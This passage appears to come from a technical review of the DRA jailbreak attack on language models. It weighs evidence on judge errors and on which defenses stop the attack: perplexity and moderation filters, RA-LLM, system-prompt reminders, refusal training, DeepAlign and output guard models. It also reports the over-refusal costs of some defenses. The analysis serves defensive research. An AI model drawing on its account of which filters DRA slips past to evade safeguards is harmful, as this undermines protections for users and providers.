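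DRA also keeps trying until its judge reports a success or it reaches its limit. Every retry gives the judge another chance to accept a bad answer. If a judge wrongly accepted 5% of failed answers, and the tries were independent, it would report at least one false success in 20 tries with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

This probably isn't the main explanation for DRA's original results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because most of those successes came within a few queries. It matters more for questions that took the attack many attempts.

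Tuning an attack on the test questions can also inflate its success rate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) chooses each attack's settings on one set of prompts and measures its success on another. It warns that an attack's published success rate may not hold under the benchmark's conditions. Liu and colleagues do not mention using a separate set of questions to develop their prompt templates.

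### Models released in 2026

There appear to be no published DRA results for any model released in 2026. Luo and Han tested 19 attacks that year, but DRA was not among them. *aiXamine* (2026), a benchmark that covers newer models, uses three other attacks. MLCommons describes its attacks only in general terms.

Results for similar attacks are mixed. CodeAttack also hides a request for the model to piece together. In Luo and Han's tests, which allowed up to 36 tries per request, it succeeded on 97% of requests to GPT-4o but only 24% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. *aiXamine* scores each model out of 100 for resisting an attack. Against Cipher, GPT-4o scored 64.9, GPT-5 96.8 and Gemini 3 96.2. Against PAIR, which adapts to the model's replies, the same models scored 5, 75 and 20. DRA disguises the request, as Cipher does, and adjusts after each failure, as PAIR does.

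Even these results are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. GPT-5 scored 96.8, which suggests that Cipher hardly ever works on it, but Chen and colleagues reported a 61% success rate for Cipher on GPT-5. The published DRA prompts would probably do poorly against the best-guarded models of 2026, but that is a guess based on GPT-5's low score and on how well newer models resist other disguises.

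## Which defenses stop it

A provider can try to stop DRA by checking the prompt, training the model differently, or checking the answer before the user sees it. Liu and colleagues found that prompt checks barely helped, while a second model that monitored the conversation stopped every attack. Later results for prompt checks contradict each other. Newer training methods and answer checks look more promising, although some also make a model refuse harmless requests.

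### Checking the prompt

Liu and colleagues took 83 DRA prompts that had already worked on Llama-2 and tried them against four defenses. For each defense they reported a pass rate:

defense pass rate = prompts that get past the defense / 83

Three of the four defenses examine the prompt. OpenAI's moderation filter, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught one prompt, so 98.8% of the prompts passed. A perplexity filter, which rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a set threshold, caught none. RA-LLM makes several copies of a prompt, deletes random parts of each, and sends them to the model. If the model refuses enough of the copies, RA-LLM treats the original prompt as a jailbreak. RA-LLM also caught none.

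A perplexity filter protects well against attacks like GCG, which add strings of near-gibberish, but DRA's prompts are mostly readable. RA-LLM works best against prompts that fail when a few words are removed, but DRA's prompts usually still work.

These pass rates cover only prompts that had already succeeded. Over all 120 questions, the moderation filter would have lowered DRA's success rate on Llama-2 from 69.2% (83/120) to 68.3% (82/120).

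Chen and colleagues got very different results when they tested DRA on Vicuna-7B with 29 defenses. The table shows a selection.

| Defense | How it protects | DRA success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects prompts that a model finds unexpected | 20% |
| RA-LLM | Deletes parts of the prompt and looks for refusals | 6% |
| SelfReminder | Reminds the model to answer safely | 1% |
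| GoalPriority | Tells the model to put safety before helpfulness | 38% |
| Safety-Tuned | Adds safety examples to the model's training | 16% |
| C-advipo | Trains the model on artificially disturbed inputs | 55% |
| Self-Defense | Has the model recheck its own answer | 19% |
| GuardReasoner | Has another model reason about whether the answer is safe | 11% |

The results differ partly because the teams measured different things. A pass rate covers only prompts that succeeded without the defense, while an attack success rate also counts requests on which DRA would have failed anyway. Assuming the perplexity filter never turned a failed attack into a successful one, it let through about 26% (20/78) of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on Vicuna, which is still far below 100%.

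The filter's threshold could explain more. Liu and colleagues used recommended or default settings for their defenses, while Chen and colleagues do not report a threshold. A stricter filter blocks more attacks but also more ordinary prompts. In Luo and Han's tests, which did not include DRA, a perplexity filter reduced attack success by an average of only 19.2% and lowered the models' scores on ordinary questions by 8.9%.

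The choice of judge may also matter, since DRA's scores vary so much from one judge to another. Chen and colleagues do not say which judge scored the defended models. A much harsher judge probably isn't the main explanation, though, because several other attacks scored as high against at least one defense as they did against none. The LAA attack, for example, scored 72% both with no defense and with the JBShield defense.

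More likely, the team replayed old prompts. Their published software reads attack prompts from a saved file when it tests a defense, so DRA may not have been able to adjust its prompts after a failure. A prompt that worked once may also fail when reused, even with no defense. This could be why even the least effective of the 29 defenses, C-advipo, appears to cut DRA's success rate from 78% to 55%.

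The RA-LLM result is the hardest to believe. The defense reportedly worked better on Vicuna than on Llama-2, but it should work worse there, because it relies on the protected model's own refusals and Vicuna has little safety training. Five of DRA's six authors later tested RA-LLM on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 520 harmful requests, and DRA's success rate fell only from 93.7% to 84.6%. That test was hardly independent, but its result fits the way RA-LLM works. It would be unwise to rely on the 6% figure until someone else reproduces it.

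### Giving the model stricter instructions

A provider can also change the system prompt instead of the user's prompt. In the main experiments, Llama-2 had a long system prompt that told it to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content. When Liu and colleagues replaced this with a single sentence asking for a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, DRA's success rate rose from 69.2% to 94.2%, and the average number of queries per success fell from 4.18 to 2.96.

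The strict system prompt protected Llama-2 on about 30 of the 120 questions, which is useful for a defense that needs no retraining or second model. But DRA still worked on more than two thirds of the questions, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a strict system prompt can "effectively defend" against jailbreaks.

The strict prompt also led Llama-2 to refuse harmless requests. After receiving complaints, Meta stopped using the prompt by default, explaining that overly broad instructions to be cautious can cause false refusals. Many people who ran Llama-2 after that change probably used a less protected model than the one in the main DRA experiments.

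On Vicuna, by contrast, SelfReminder seemed to stop DRA almost completely. So did ICD, which puts examples of safe behavior in the prompt for the model to imitate. GoalPriority is also just an instruction, but DRA still succeeded 38% of the time against it. Luo and Han found much smaller effects when they averaged over five other attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. A safety reminder reduced attack success by 18.1% and ICD by 12.1%. Using ICD and then the reminder reduced it by 30.5%, but scores on ordinary questions fell by 13.9%.

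DRA may be unusually sensitive to such reminders because it depends on steering the model towards compliance, and a reminder steers it away. But then it is puzzling that Llama-2, a much better trained model with strict instructions, still complied most of the time. The attack could be retried in the Llama-2 experiment but perhaps not in the Vicuna one, which may account for much of the difference.

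### Training the model to stop partway

Liu and colleagues trace DRA's success to a positional bias, so they first recommend correcting the training data. Developers would include harmful instructions in many forms, in both completions and queries, so that the model learns to respond safely wherever the harmful text appears. The researchers say this would directly mitigate DRA but significantly increase training costs, though they report no experiment to support either claim.

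Decoupled Refusal Training, the method in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, comes close to this proposal. It combines two kinds of training. Given a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a safe answer r, the first teaches the model to switch to r after an opening stretch of h, cut off at a random point. The second teaches it to produce the word "sorry" at every position in h. The quantity that training tries to minimize is

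loss = −log π(r | x, h_<k) − Σₜ log π("sorry" | x, h_<t)

Here h_<k is the harmful answer up to the random cut, and h_<t is the harmful answer before position t. The first term is small when the model is likely to switch to the safe answer after the cut, and the second is small when it is likely to refuse at every position. A 200-token harmful answer therefore trains the model to refuse at 200 positions, compared with one in the first kind of training. The harmful text serves only as context, so the model doesn't learn to write it.

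The first kind of training alone had failed against CodeAttack. With both kinds, CodeAttack's success rate on Llama-3-70B fell from 86% to 21.5%, and the average success rate over six attacks fell from 70.6% to 8.8%. On Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which already had extensive safety training, the method reduced the average from 34.9% to 2.2%.

They used only 3,000 harmful requests for this, alongside 60,000 examples of ordinary helpful answers. This suggests the extra data can be less expensive than Liu and colleagues feared, at least for a developer who is fine-tuning a model anyway.

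The method made Llama-3-70B-Instruct less useful. Its average score on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following fell from 89.3 to 87.0. More seriously, the model began to refuse harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python program. It refused 64.0% of these, compared with 18.8% after standard safety training. Adding 200 such questions to the training data brought the rate down to 18.0%, while average attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The added questions came from the same collection as the test questions, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of harmless request.

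None of the six attacks was DRA. The CodeAttack result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often a model trained this way would answer a DRA prompt.

Five of DRA's six authors later developed a training method called DeepAlign and tested it on DRA. DeepAlign changes a model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model uses to represent text. During training, the model receives a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer. DeepAlign pushes its hidden states away from those for harmful text and towards those for a safe answer to a harmless version of the request. It also keeps the hidden states for harmless conversations close to their original values so that the model remains useful.

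On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DeepAlign reduced DRA's success rate from 93.7% to zero on 520 requests. It also reduced the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused, from 11.9% to 10.1%. Circuit Breaker, an older method that also changes how a model represents harmful conversations, reduced DRA's success rate to zero too, but with it the model refused 53.7% of those harmless requests.

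This is the best evidence so far that training can stop DRA. The researchers trained on an existing set of harmful requests and answers instead of building one around DRA's puzzles. The result fits the prediction that learning to recover from harmful text would help even without examples of disguised requests. It doesn't settle why DRA works, because DeepAlign changes the model's hidden states directly, which may also help the model recognize disguised requests. A success rate of zero for the published attack also doesn't guarantee that later versions will fail.

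Adding conventional safety training may help a weakly protected model. Safety-Tuned adds ordinary safety examples, which Liu and colleagues consider insufficient, yet DRA's success rate on Vicuna with this defense was 16%. DRA still worked on most questions against Llama-2, which had far more safety training than Vicuna, so the 16% figure deserves the same caution as the other results in that table.

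### Checking the answer

An output check has a particular advantage against DRA because the model restates the disguised request in plain words, so the check can cover both the request and any harmful help that follows.

The fourth defense that Liu and colleagues tested, Bergeron, uses a second model to examine the prompt and monitor the main model's response, correcting it where necessary. It let none of the 83 prompts through, which is far better than the other three defenses did. The result does not show that Bergeron is perfect, because a defense with a true pass rate of 3.5% would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 83 prompts, assuming the attempts were independent.

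Liu and colleagues credit Bergeron's check on the response with stopping DRA, and conclude that the attack can get past input defenses but not output defenses. The conclusion is plausible, but Bergeron is poor evidence for it because it checks both the prompt and the response. To find out which check stopped the attack, the researchers would have had to switch off one at a time.

Chen and colleagues tested three defenses that they classify as output checks. DRA's success rate on Vicuna was 11% with GuardReasoner, 19% with Self-Defense and 26% with Aligner, which uses a small model to correct the main model's answers. The success rate averaged 19% across the output checks and 18% across the nine input defenses, so these results don't support the view that only output checks work. The doubts about replayed prompts apply here too.

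Liu and colleagues considered Bergeron impractical because it took an average of 42.61 seconds per prompt. RA-LLM took 10.10 seconds, the moderation filter 0.78 and the perplexity filter 0.23. Bergeron also made ordinary answers much worse. When five of DRA's authors later tested it on Llama-2-7B, the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of a GPT-4 model fell from 12.4% to 1.5%.

They were right that Bergeron is too slow, but other output checks may not be. Luo and Han tested guard models, which are language models trained to spot harmful conversations, on a modern data-center chip. Two guards on the prompt and two on the answer added an average of 0.48 seconds to the response time of an eight-billion-parameter model, about a ninetieth of Bergeron's time. The comparison is rough because the teams used different setups and Luo and Han timed ordinary questions instead of attacks.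 Still, many services could accept a half-second delay.

The drawback is the extra hardware needed to run the four guards, which together have about 35 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the model they were protecting. The difference would be noticeable to someone running a small model at home, though it might be negligible for a company with a very large model.

### Combining defenses

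Luo and Han wanted to know whether several defenses together do better than one. They chose five attacks to represent different families and calculated

average reduction = (1/5) × Σ (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before

so that a fall from 80% to 20% counts as a reduction of 75%. The best single defense, a guard model called WildGuard that screened prompts, achieved 79.9%. The four-guard combination achieved 94.6%. Adding a safety reminder and a third guard on the answer raised this to 97.4%, but also increased the delay to 2.16 seconds.

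Combining defenses doesn't always help much. WildGuard alone reduced attack success by 70.8% when it checked answers, slightly more than two other guards used together. The benefit depends on whether the second defense catches attacks that the first misses.

Pairing WildGuard with PromptGuard, an 86-million-parameter model, gave a reduction of 86.7% using input checks alone, with no measurable delay. When Luo and Han tried their recommended combinations on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this pair caused the fewest false refusals. It rejected three of 250 harmless prompts (1.2%), while the larger combinations rejected between 7.2% and 8.0%. Without any defense, neither model refused any of them. The prompts were deliberately close to the boundary of what a model should refuse, so the rates for everyday questions are probably lower.

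These tests covered five attacks, none of which was DRA. One of them, SeqBreak, also disguises the request, but an average over all five is weak evidence of how well a defense stops DRA. A provider wanting protection from DRA would have good reason to include a check on the model's answer, even though the cheapest combination of defenses doesn't have one.
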